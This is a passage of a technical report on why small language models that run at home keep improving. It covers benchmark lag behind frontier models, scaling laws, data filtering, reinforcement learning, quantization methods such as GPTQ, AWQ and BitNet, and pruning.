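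Few people could run these models at home. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, so its weights take up 550 GB at 4 bits per parameter, and holding them in memory would take 18 RTX 5090 cards. A company or university with a server can run it, and so can anyone willing to rent one.

Two models released within a month of each other provide an estimate of the extra delay for home computers. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a server-sized model from January 2026, scored 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a level GPT-5 had passed nearly six months earlier, in August 2025. By the same method, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which fits on a gaming card, lagged by at least ten months. At the start of 2026, then, a model that fit on a gaming card took roughly four months longer to match the frontier than a server-sized one.

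### Private tests show a longer lag

All these estimates depend on benchmarks, and many benchmarks have public questions that can end up in training text. This is less likely with a private benchmark, whose questions only the testers hold.

In 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by roughly 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on eight private ones. These figures come from about 110 comparisons, each measuring the time between a closed model first passing a given score, usually a multiple of 5%, and an open-weight model doing the same. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has grown since.

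Training on the test is probably not the only reason the lag looks longer on private benchmarks. People who run these benchmarks often test open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions from the developer, and a faulty setup at the host can lower a model's score. Some of the private tests are also not fully private. OpenAI had access to problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, which could have raised the scores of its closed models. Both problems would exaggerate the lag. But developers also train on the kinds of task that appear in private benchmarks, so the lag in everyday work could be longer than even these tests suggest.

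The new version of the Intelligence Index fits the same pattern. Private test sets or held-out answers now account for 60% of it, and the gap between the best closed and open-weight models widened from 3 points to 12, according to Artificial Analysis. The company changed several of the tests at the same time, so privacy can't explain all of the increase. The results also vary widely from test to test. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, and beat every closed model. On a related test of scientific research tasks, it scored 34%, while the best closed model scored 63%.

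Epoch AI suspects that developers of small models do more tuning, so these models may be affected even more. Qwen's published results, reported by 智东西, include one suggestive case. Qwen4-35B-A3B scored slightly higher than Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with over 100 billion parameters, on the software test DeepSWE (61.8 against 58.7). But on FrontierCode, a software test with private tasks, Qwen4-35B-A3B scored only 16.1 against the larger model's 27.1.

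Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier on private tests than on public ones. If the lag for small models grows in the same proportion, Epoch AI's estimate of 6 to 12 months becomes about 11 to 22 months. This extrapolates from larger models, but it is a sensible allowance for anyone who needs a home model to handle unfamiliar work rather than score well on a known test.

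## Why do newly trained small models match older large ones?

Most of the improvement in small models comes from how developers train them. Compared with 2020, developers use far more text per parameter, choose it more carefully, and train models on problems whose answers a program can check. Better model designs also help, though some reduce computation more than memory use.

### The Chinchilla result

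Until 2022, companies trained very large models on comparatively little text. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion, and both were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that this wasted computation. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens to find the combination that gave the best model for a fixed amount of training computation. They found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in proportion. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter.

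To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks and scored 67.5% on MMLU, over seven points higher. At 16 bits per weight, it needs 140 GB of memory, compared with 560 GB for Gopher. This fourfold reduction required no extra training computation, but developers could only make it once.

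### Training far past the balance

The Chinchilla rule minimises the computation needed to train a model of a given quality, but leaves out the computation needed to run it. Training a smaller model on more text can reach the same quality with more training computation, and the model then needs less computation for every token it processes. Going well past the rule's 20 tokens per parameter therefore makes sense if a developer expects heavy use or wants the model to fit on a home computer. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) added the computation needed for use to the calculation and tested the idea on small models, whose quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter.

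Developers now routinely train small models on very large amounts of text. The 8-billion-parameter model in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) was trained on 10.5 trillion tokens, or about 1,300 per parameter. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion, or about 4,500 per parameter.

The loss formula gives an idea of what the extra text buys. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated its constants from Hoffmann's data:

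loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 ÷ N^0.3478 + 2085.43 ÷ D^0.3658

N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text. The first number is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable.

For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the size term is 0.081 and the data term 0.075, which together make 0.157 before rounding. Halving the model to 35 billion parameters raises the size term to 0.104. To reach the same loss, the data term has to fall to 0.053, and that takes 2.6 times as much text. Each token costs half as much to train on, so the total training computation rises by only 30%. Further reductions quickly become more expensive:

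| Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Training text for the same loss | Tokens per parameter | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 35 GB | 1.4 trillion tokens | 20 | 1× |
| 35 billion | 17.5 GB | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 1.3× |
| 17.5 billion | 8.8 GB | 29 trillion | 1,700 | 5.2× |
| 12 billion | 6 GB | 1,300 trillion | 108,000 | 160× |
| 8.75 billion | 4.4 GB | No amount is enough | – | – |

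For models with fewer than about 10.7 billion parameters, the size term alone is more than 0.157, so no amount of text of the same kind will close the gap.

Training the 35-billion-parameter version takes about 1.8 × 10²³ more operations than training Chinchilla. Running it takes 70 billion fewer operations per token, so the developer makes up for the extra training after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use. Someone who downloads the weights doesn't have to do the training, so they benefit from the first token.

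The table extrapolates a long way, because the data used to fit the re-estimated formula stop at 16 billion parameters and 318 billion tokens, according to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026). *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* also found that formulas fitted this way overestimate the benefit of very large amounts of text, so a 17.5-billion-parameter model would probably need more than 29 trillion tokens.

Judging by test scores, small models have nevertheless gone below the apparent minimum. Gemma 4 E2B, a Google model from 2026 with 5 billion parameters, scores 67.4% on a multilingual version of MMLU, almost exactly Chinchilla's score on the original. The tests differ, and Gemma reasons before it answers. But developers have also improved the quality of the text and the design of the models, both of which the minimum assumes are fixed.

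### Better training text

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the effect of better text from that of better models. They took one published model recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the computation needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains overlap, since the combined improvement was about 15-fold over the whole period, or 1.57-fold a year, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying them would give.

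Newer training datasets cover much more of the web and filter it better. Patel and Han suggest that filtering helps small models most, because they have little capacity to spare for useless text, while large models can absorb a lot of it. This is plausible, but Patel and Han didn't test it on large models. Their largest training runs used 10¹⁹ operations, tens of thousands of times fewer than Chinchilla's.

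The newest collection in their comparison, UltraFineWeb, comes from the MiniCPM team, which describes its filter in *MiniCPM4* (2025). The team first trained a 1-billion-parameter model almost to completion. To judge a batch of text, they trained this model on 10 billion more tokens, 30% of them from the batch, and checked whether its scores rose. Each test took 110 hours of GPU time, compared with about 1,200 for training a new model. The team then used the text that passed to train a simple classifier, which sorted the whole collection on ordinary processors.

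The team also trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens from each of several sources. The average score on nine English tests was 42.3 with FineWeb, a widely used collection, and 45.9 with the filtered version. The best alternative, an existing selection of educational pages called FineWeb-edu, scored 44.6, only 1.3 points below the filtered version.

The team reports a much larger effect for the full model, MiniCPM4-8B, which performs about as well as Qwen3-8B with 22% of the training text. This effect reflects everything the team did differently. Both models have 8 billion parameters, so the saving is in training and not in memory. But a developer who needs less text to reach a given level can use the rest of the training budget to make a small model more capable.

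Filtering can only select from existing text, so developers also use language models to write or rewrite training text. The MiniCPM team used open models with under 10 billion parameters to clean up and reorganise web pages and fill in missing steps of reasoning. Patel and Han did not test synthetic text, so their 12-fold figure excludes any gain from it.

### Practice on problems with checkable answers

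In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. The method works best when a program can check the result, such as a numerical answer in mathematics or code that must pass tests. Developers use it to teach models to reason in writing before they answer.

The scores in Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) fit this explanation. Google pre-trained Gemma 4 much as it did Gemma 3, and names the written reasoning as a significant difference in the training that followed.

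| Test | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 20.8% | 37.5% | 89.2% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 29.1% | 44.0% | 80.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 42.4% | 43.4% | 84.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 67.6% | 60.0% | 85.2% |

E2B is far smaller than Gemma 3 27B but clearly beats it in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. It matches the larger model on science and does worse on broad knowledge. These scores don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the newer models also write more text for each answer, which takes longer.

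Alibaba's models also improved on software tasks. Alibaba Cloud's April 2026 announcement, *Qwen3.6-27B*, reports that the company's new 27-billion-parameter model beats its previous flagship, which has 397 billion parameters, on every major coding test. Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen3.6-27B* that the full-precision download shrank from 807 GB to 55.6 GB. Some of the margins are small, though. On SWE-bench Pro, Alibaba reports 53.5% for the small model and 50.9% for the large one, while Meta lists the same small model at 50.2%. Alibaba used its own test software and corrected some faulty tasks, which may explain why its figure is higher. It is safer to call the two models equal on this test, even though one is 15 times the size of the other.

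Reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, since otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a study of a 135-million-parameter model trained on one GPU, concludes that training a model to reason this way seems to require a more capable starting model or a larger one. Developers of small models above that size often address this by first training on a stronger model's outputs. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) reports that this stage consistently improved the results of later reinforcement learning.

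ModelBest combines the two methods in a different order. Its team used 16 specialised models for MiniCPM5-2B (Cornelißen, 2026, *MiniCPM5-2B*). MiniCPM5-15B, a mixture-of-experts model released in December 2026, merges the abilities of 22 such models. The company reports that MiniCPM5-15B scored 64.1 on IMO-ProofBench, a test of mathematical proofs, while none of the ten other models it compared, some with around 30 billion parameters, scored above 35.8.

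### Changes of design

Mixture-of-experts designs help more when computation is scarce than when memory is. *MobileMoE* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents phone-sized versions that match ordinary models with a quarter to half as many operations per token, but the phone still has to store every expert.

For Muse Glimmer, Meta compared ordinary (dense) and mixture-of-experts models that would fit in 32 GB of memory. It trained series of small models of each kind and projected the results to full size. The dense design used training computation 2 to 2.5 times as efficiently, even though the mixture-of-experts designs could process far more text with the same amount of computation, so Meta chose a dense model. A dense model is probably the better choice for a computer with little memory but a fast processor, while a mixture-of-experts model suits a machine with plenty of slow memory.

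ModelBest tries to get around the memory problem by loading experts only when the model needs them. It trained MiniCPM5-15B to predict which experts the next layer will use, so the phone can fetch them in advance. On an iPhone 18 Pro Max, the model generates 30 tokens a second in about 3 GB of memory, and 52 without the memory limit, according to Sina's *刚刚，面壁智能开源端侧新王炸！2.5B 的速度，IMO & CMO 金牌的脑子* (2026).

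Other changes reduce the key-value cache. In the larger Gemma 4 models, some layers use the same numbers as both keys and values, which contributes to a 37.5% cut in the part of the cache that grows with the text. E2B also keeps nearly half its parameters in lookup tables, like the one in Qwen4-35B-A3B. Google describes E2B as ten times smaller than Gemma 3 27B, but this counts only the 2.3 billion parameters outside the tables. If all 5 billion are counted, E2B is about five times smaller.

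### Much of the gain depends on the training budget

An earlier estimate put the total improvement in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of this improvement by removing modern changes from a small model one at a time and measuring how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together, including the change of basic architecture, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for better text, mixture-of-experts designs and better ways of splitting text into tokens still left the total improvement below 100-fold.

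They then repeated the comparison at several sizes. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, gained efficiency relative to its predecessor, the LSTM, as training runs grew, with its advantage rising from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within their experiments. Extrapolating to a typical large training run of 2023, they estimated a total efficiency improvement of 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers and the Chinchilla rebalancing together account for 88% of that improvement on a logarithmic scale.

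The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) goes too far in treating them as conclusive evidence that progress has mainly favoured large scales. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that small errors in the slopes they extrapolated could noticeably change the total. Their study also ends in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. They cite a separate estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training computation, though each answer costs more.

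Small models can benefit from scale-dependent improvements because "scale" here means training computation, and small models are now trained with a lot of it. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, LLM-jp-4's 8-billion-parameter model took 5.0 × 10²³ operations to train, nearly as many as Chinchilla (5.9 × 10²³) and almost 40 times the number that Gundlach and colleagues used for 2023. A small model trained this heavily gets most of the benefit of those improvements, but one trained by a university group with a thousandth of the computation would not. The small models that people run at home therefore come largely from companies with large data centres.

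### Have small models only learned the tests?

Leaked test questions could also make scores rise. The best check is to use questions written after a model was trained, and the AIME 2026 mathematics contest, held in February 2026, nearly meets that standard. Gemma 4's pre-training text ends in January 2025, yet the 12-billion-parameter version scores 77.5% and the 31-billion-parameter version 89.2%. Muse Glimmer's text ends on 4 January 2026, and it scores 94.7%. Both companies also filtered or screened for test questions. These dates cover only pre-training, so newer problems could have entered at a later stage, but leaked answers probably don't explain most of such a large gain. A more likely explanation is practice on many similar contest problems, which produces a real but narrow skill.

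LMArena, now called Arena, is a broader check because its users write their own questions. In June 2026, Gemma 4 31B had a rating of 1,451, about the same as Moonshot's trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 Thinking (1,450). Gemma 3 27B had 1,366, so voters would prefer Gemma 4's answer to Gemma 3's about 62% of the time. Memorised answers can't explain this improvement, although a more appealing style might explain part of it.

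Small models look weaker on tests published after their release. Meta's report on Muse Glimmer is dated 26 October 2026, one day before version 5 of the Intelligence Index appeared. In Meta's comparison, the model is competitive with Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B, but it scores only 6 on the new index, while the slightly smaller Qwen3.8-27B scores 20. Version 5 is harder for every model, so a low score alone is not evidence of memorisation. But the gap between these two models of similar size suggests that models differ greatly in how well their good results on familiar tests carry over to new ones.

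MiniCPM5-15B is an extreme case. Sina reports that, with extra running time to check and revise its proofs, the model scored 32 out of 42 on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The gold medal cutoff was 29. The olympiad took place months before the model's release, so its training text could have included the solutions. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis scored the model 11 on the Intelligence Index. That is nearly twice the score of Muse Glimmer, which has twice as many parameters, but far below Claude Fable 5.2's 65.

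## How far can quantization shrink a model?

Better training lets developers reach a given ability with fewer parameters. Quantization reduces the memory each parameter takes up, and it works on models that already exist. Going from 16 bits per parameter to 4 usually reduces accuracy only slightly. Below 4 bits, accuracy falls quickly, and few bits are left to remove.

### Rounding with a shared scale

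A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so quantization software replaces each weight with the nearest of a few evenly spaced levels. It divides the weights into blocks, often of 32 to 128, and gives each block its own scale. A common 4-bit version uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7:

scale = largest weight in the block, ignoring its sign ÷ 7

stored number = weight ÷ scale, rounded to a whole number

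restored weight = stored number × scale

For a block of just four weights, 0.70, −0.32, 0.14 and 0.24, the scale is 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.10.

| Weight | Weight ÷ scale | Stored number | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| −0.32 | −3.2 | −3 | −0.30 | 0.02 |
| 0.14 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.24 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The scales take up memory too. *1-Bit Wonder* (Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses one 16-bit scale for every 64 weights, which adds 16 ÷ 64 = 0.25 bits per weight and turns a 4-bit format into a 4.25-bit one. The 8-bit file of Qwen3-32B works out at 8.5 bits per weight, which is what one 16-bit scale for every 32 weights would give.

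A single large weight can make the other weights in its block less accurate. If the first weight were 2.80 instead of 0.70, the scale would rise to 0.40, and the other three weights would be rounded to −0.40, 0 and 0.40. Their errors would be about four times as large. Smaller blocks limit this effect to fewer weights but need more scales.

### GPTQ and AWQ

A model multiplies each weight by an input, so a rounding error in a weight matters more where the inputs are large. Simple rounding doesn't account for this, but two methods from 2022 and 2023 do. Both run a small sample of text through the model to record the inputs that each layer receives.

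Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, look for rounded weights that change each layer's output as little as possible. If W is the layer's original weights, Ŵ the rounded ones and X the recorded inputs, the aim is to minimise

‖WX − ŴX‖²

GPTQ rounds the weights one after another. After each one, it adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to make up for the error:

correction = −(w − rounded w) ÷ [H⁻¹]qq × (column q of H⁻¹), where H = 2XXᵀ

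Here w is the weight in position q, and H records how strongly the inputs vary together. Suppose the weights 0.14 and 0.24 from the example always receive the same input. Then only their sum, 0.38, affects the output. Simple rounding gives 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30, an error of 0.08. GPTQ rounds 0.14 to 0.10 and adds the missing 0.04 to the next weight, which becomes 0.28 and rounds to 0.30. The sum is now 0.40, an error of 0.02.

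An earlier method worked out the best order for quantizing the weights in each row separately, which was far too slow for large models. Frantar and colleagues found that using the same fixed order for all rows did almost as well, so the program could share most of the calculation between rows. Their method, GPTQ, took about four hours of GPU time to quantize a model with 175 billion parameters. At 3 bits per weight, such a model takes up 66 GB instead of 350 GB and fits on a single 80 GB A100.

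In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) observed that a few weights matter far more than the rest. They stored OPT-6.7B, a Meta model from 2022, at 3 bits per weight and measured its perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens.

| Treatment of OPT-6.7B | Perplexity (lower is better) |
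|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 10.86 |
| Simple rounding to 3 bits | 23.54 |
| Same, but 1% of weight channels kept at 16 bits, chosen by the size of the weights | 22.37 |
| Same, but 1% kept at 16 bits, chosen by the size of the inputs | 11.39 |
| AWQ, all weights at 3 bits | 11.39 |

Keeping the weights with the largest inputs at 16 bits removed nearly all the damage, while doing the same for the largest weights hardly helped. Mixing 3-bit and 16-bit weights is awkward for the hardware, so AWQ instead multiplies the important weights by a factor before rounding and divides the matching inputs by the same factor, which leaves the product unchanged.

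In the four-weight example, suppose that 0.14 is the important weight. Doubling it gives 0.28, which rounds to 0.30. The input is halved to compensate, so the weight acts as 0.15. The error falls from 0.04 to 0.01, and the scale stays at 0.10 because 0.28 is smaller than 0.70. A factor that is too large would raise the block's scale and harm the other weights. On OPT-6.7B, raising the factor from 2 to 4 worsened perplexity from 11.92 to 12.36. AWQ therefore tries several settings for each layer and keeps the best. *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025) explains that the division usually adds no computation when the model runs, because the software can build it into the preceding layer.

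Both methods are old by the standards of the field, but researchers still build on them. *Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration for Large Language Models* (2026) extends both, and *G$^2$PTQ* (2026) aims to improve GPTQ's error correction. The bigger change since 2023 is that some developers now prepare their own models for 4 bits during training.

### Training a model for low precision

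GPTQ and AWQ are forms of post-training quantization, which compresses a finished model in hours. In quantization-aware training, the model learns to work with rounded weights. The training program keeps a full-precision copy of the weights and rounds them each time the model makes a prediction. It then applies each training update to the full-precision copy, where small changes can add up until a weight rounds to the next level. At the end, the developer publishes only the rounded weights. Quantization-aware training takes more computation and memory than ordinary training, so developers tend to use it when post-training quantization degrades the model too much.

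Leading developers long used 16 bits, but Maskey and colleagues see a recent trend towards 4-bit block formats, citing Moonshot's Kimi K2. Moonshot used quantization-aware training for Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter reasoning model released in November 2025. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, has 117 billion parameters, most of them stored at 4.25 bits each. Its weights take up roughly 62 GB, compared with 234 GB at 16 bits, so the model runs on one 80 GB chip. Google's quantization-aware version of Gemma 3 27B needs about 14 GB for its weights instead of 54 GB.

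The published size of a model released at 4 bits already includes the saving from quantization. Someone who downloads gpt-oss-120b can't make it four times smaller again with a similar loss of accuracy.

Microsoft's BitNet models go much further. In the 1.58-bit version, each weight is −1, 0 or 1 times a scale, and a choice between three values takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. With so few levels, a scale based on the largest weight would turn most of the others into zeros, so BitNet uses the average size of the weights instead. In the four-weight example, the average is 0.35, and the weights become 0.35, −0.35, 0 and 0.35. The signs survive, but most of the differences in size are lost. A model with 2 billion parameters needs 0.4 GB in this format, compared with 4 GB at 16 bits.

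*pQuant* (2026) found that BitNet models still had higher loss than 16-bit models of the same size at 1.3 billion parameters, and the gap did not close as the models grew. The paper's own design nearly matched the 16-bit model by adding several 8-bit parts, which use up some of the memory saved.

A low-bit model may still be the better choice if it fits more parameters in the same memory. To test this, Maskey and colleagues trained three models whose weights take up about 7.8 GB each. All three had the same training, on 150 billion tokens.

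| | 4 billion parameters, 16 bits | 12 billion, 4 bits | 31 billion, 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 33.2 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27.9 | 48.5 | 45.3 |
| HumanEval Instruct (programming) | 26.2 | 36.0 | 42.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 51.2 | 63.5 | 62.7 |
| Tokens per second, one user | 89 | 79 | 61 |

Both low-bit models clearly beat the 16-bit one. Going from 4 bits to 1 brought much less improvement. The 1-bit model was solidly better at programming, barely better on MMLU and slightly worse on the other two tests. It was also slower and took about 2.6 times as much computation to train as the 4-bit one.

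The label "1-bit" also overstates the saving. The layers that convert tokens into numbers and back stayed at 16 bits, and the 31-billion-parameter model averages about 2 bits per parameter, at 7.8 GB. It was also trained on only about five tokens per parameter, compared with about 4,500 for Qwen3-8B, so the experiment doesn't show that 1-bit weights would work as well in a heavily trained model.

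### Does more training make models harder to compress?

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found that the amount of training text makes a large difference to post-training quantization. They trained 465 small models and compressed each one to several precisions. The loss added by quantization followed the formula

added loss = C × (D^γ₁ ÷ N^γ₂) × e^(−P ÷ γ₃)

where P is the number of bits per weight after quantization, D and N again stand for training tokens and parameters, and the other letters are constants. The fitted value of γ₁ is 0.51, so ten times as much text makes the damage about 3.2 times as large. With γ₃ at 0.59, each bit removed multiplies it by about 5.4. Going from 4 bits to 3 is therefore far more harmful than going from 5 to 4, and at 2 bits the damage is about 30 times what it is at 4.

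Training on more text brings diminishing returns while the damage from quantization keeps growing, so beyond some point more training makes the compressed model worse. Kumar and colleagues found this pattern with GPTQ, AWQ and simple rounding. They suggest that a model packs more information into its weights as it trains, so the same rounding error destroys more information.

This would make the small, heavily trained models that run on home computers the hardest to compress. For models trained on well over 1,000 tokens per parameter, Kumar and colleagues expect the effect to become noticeable at around 5 bits and to dominate below that. At 8 bits, the effect would do harm only after training on an unrealistic amount of text. They warn that the constants in their formula depend on the models and data used. They based the formula on models with 30 to 220 million parameters and measured only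 loss, not performance on tasks.

In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025), Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping tested the claim on much larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. They used GPTQ to compress hundreds of versions that developers had saved during training. Their results point to a different cause, the learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each training step. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training.

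The clearest example is SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. The damage from 4-bit quantization rose early in training, then stayed roughly constant up to about 10 trillion tokens, while the learning rate was constant. When the learning rate fell, the damage rose sharply. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also trained their own 160-million-parameter models on between 10 and 100 billion tokens. After the learning rate had fallen, quantization did similar damage to all of them, despite the tenfold range in training data.

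When researchers later repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment with its original learning-rate schedule, the damage from quantization again grew with the amount of training text. With a schedule that held the rate constant for longer, the damage grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and not at all in a 160-million-parameter one. Kumar and colleagues had also found the effect with a second schedule, but only on their smallest model, and that schedule lowered the rate steadily too. The newer study is more convincing because it separates the effect of the learning rate from that of the amount of text and covers models of realistic size. Developers still lower the learning rate before release, so quantization damages finished models more than half-trained ones. But developers can reduce the damage, for example by using a higher learning rate or by averaging several saved versions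 of the weights.

A paper at the ICML 2026 conference takes the other side. Ouyang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Noisy Channels*, borrow Claude Shannon's formula for how much information a noisy radio channel can carry. The number of parameters plays the part of the channel's bandwidth, and the training text that of the signal:

capacity = a × N^α × log₂(1 + b × D^β ÷ (c × (D × N)^γ + d × D^δ + e))

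loss = 1 ÷ capacity

The denominator represents noise, which also grows with the amount of text and the size of the model. If noise grows faster than signal, extra text or parameters eventually raise the loss.

Ouyang and colleagues used GPTQ to compress two open model families, Pythia and OLMo2, to 4, 3 and 2 bits. For the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, more training text and more parameters always helped at 4 bits. At 2 bits, the loss was lowest for a medium-sized model trained on a medium amount of text, and rose beyond that.

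The new formula fits these results only slightly better than the one from Kumar and colleagues. On the Pythia models, it explains 99.5% of the variation in loss at 4 bits, against 99.3% for the older formula, and 96.0% at 2 bits, against 95.5%. The advantage was larger when the group predicted the loss of an unseen 12-billion-parameter model (85% against 71%), but in that test they added random noise to the weights instead of quantizing them.

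The new results also rely on versions saved at different points in a single training run. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues had criticised an earlier paper by Ouyang for this, because the learning rate changes during the run. The same objection applies here, so the new results don't settle whether text or the learning rate is the cause. They are consistent with the other evidence that 4 bits is fairly safe and 2 bits is not, at least for models not trained for low precision.

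### How many bits are worth keeping?

Kumar and colleagues also proposed a formula for models trained with rounded weights. It treats lower precision as a loss of parameters:

effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P ÷ γ))

The first few bits contribute most, and by 16 bits the effective number of parameters is almost equal to the real number. The best precision depends on what a developer wants to save. Kumar and colleagues calculated that 7 to 8 bits makes the best use of a fixed amount of training computation, if the model's intermediate results are rounded as well as its weights. *QuEST* (2025) used a more stable training method and lowered the best precision to around 4 bits. Maskey and colleagues considered only the memory needed to run the model, and found that fewer bits and more parameters were always better.

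Theoretical work suggests that the number format matters too. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) finds, in a simplified mathematical model, that formats with evenly spaced levels reduce a model's effective size, while floating-point formats, whose levels are closer together near zero, preserve it.

Maskey and colleagues fitted the formula to their own models and got γ = 3.32 for a format that adapts its levels to the weights. The table below applies that value to a 32-billion-parameter model. The last column shows how much memory a larger low-bit model would need to match the 16-bit model's effective parameter count.

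| Bits per weight, with scales | Memory for 32 billion parameters | Effective parameters | Memory to match the 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 GB | 31.7 billion | 64 GB |
| 8.25 | 33 GB | 29.3 billion | 36 GB |
| 4.25 | 17 GB | 23.1 billion | 23 GB |
| 3.25 | 13 GB | 20.0 billion | 21 GB |
| 2.25 | 9 GB | 15.8 billion | 18 GB |
| 1.25 | 5 GB | 10.0 billion | 16 GB |

These figures are for models trained at the given precision. Post-training quantization does worse below 4 bits because the weights can't adjust to the lower precision. The fit comes from models with at most 3.9 billion parameters and about 50 billion training tokens, so the exact numbers may not hold for current models. The loss for a particular model also varies across knowledge, reasoning and long-text tasks.

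### A saving that developers can make only once

Going from 16 bits to 4, or 4.25 with the scales included, makes the weights 3.8 times smaller. If capability has to stay the same, the saving is about 2.7-fold, according to the table. Going from 4.25 bits to 1.25 then saves only another factor of 1.5. Even if the number of bits could approach zero, the formula would limit the total saving to 4.9-fold.

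The reduction from quantization is small compared with the yearly trends. At the densing law's rate, newly trained models achieve a 2.7-fold reduction in about five months and the remaining 1.5-fold reduction in about two. If model size falls only 3-fold a year, these reductions take about eleven months and four months.

Quantization alone could not sustain even the slower of these trends. Starting from 16 bits, a 3-fold reduction every year would leave 5.3 bits per weight after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three, which is less than the one bit a separately stored weight needs to distinguish between two values. The densing law's rate of 12-fold a year would leave 1.3 bits per weight after the first year.

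Quantizing the key-value cache gives a similar one-time saving. Storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16 shrinks Qwen3-32B's cache for 32,768 tokens from 8.6 GB to 4.3 GB. Kumar and colleagues found that models trained with a quantized cache performed well at higher precisions but quickly got worse at around 4 to 5 bits.

Speed also improves less with each reduction in precision. Maskey and colleagues' 12-billion-parameter model generated 30 tokens a second on a data-centre GPU at 16 bits per weight, 79 at 4.25 bits and 120 at 1.25 bits. The first reduction made it 2.6 times as fast and the second only 1.5 times, although each cut the number of bits by more than a factor of three.

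Most people who run models at home already use versions with about 4 bits per weight, so they have most of the memory savings quantization can provide. For them, another large drop in memory has to come from models with fewer weights.

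## Does removing weights save hardware in practice?

Pruning usually reduces a model's hardware needs by less than the share of weights removed. Dropping half the weights of a 4-bit model cuts its memory by only about a quarter, because the file must also store the positions of the remaining weights. Removing whole layers or channels avoids this overhead but damages the model more, and repairing the damage takes a lot of further training.

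### Three kinds of pruning

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, wherever they are in the model. The share of zeros is the model's sparsity. A stored zero takes up as much memory as any other number, so the file shrinks only if it leaves out the zeros and records the positions of the other weights. A simple method uses one bit per original weight to mark whether that weight was kept. At 50% sparsity, a 16-bit model then needs 16 ÷ 2 + 1 = 9 bits per original weight, and a 4-bit model needs 4 ÷ 2 + 1 = 3.

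Graphics processors gain little speed from scattered zeros because they do most of their multiplication in tensor cores, circuits that work on whole blocks of numbers and can't skip zeros in irregular positions. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* that when around half the weights were zero, earlier programs designed to skip them ran slower on an H100 than ordinary multiplication with the zeros left in, partly because the chip had to unpack the positions of the remaining weights. Their own program beat ordinary multiplication by fitting most of the remaining weights into a regular pattern that tensor cores can use. *Celty* (2026) also skips weights whose inputs are zero, and reports up to 2.8 times the speed of ordinary multiplication for a single user. This works only for models in which many inputs are zero.

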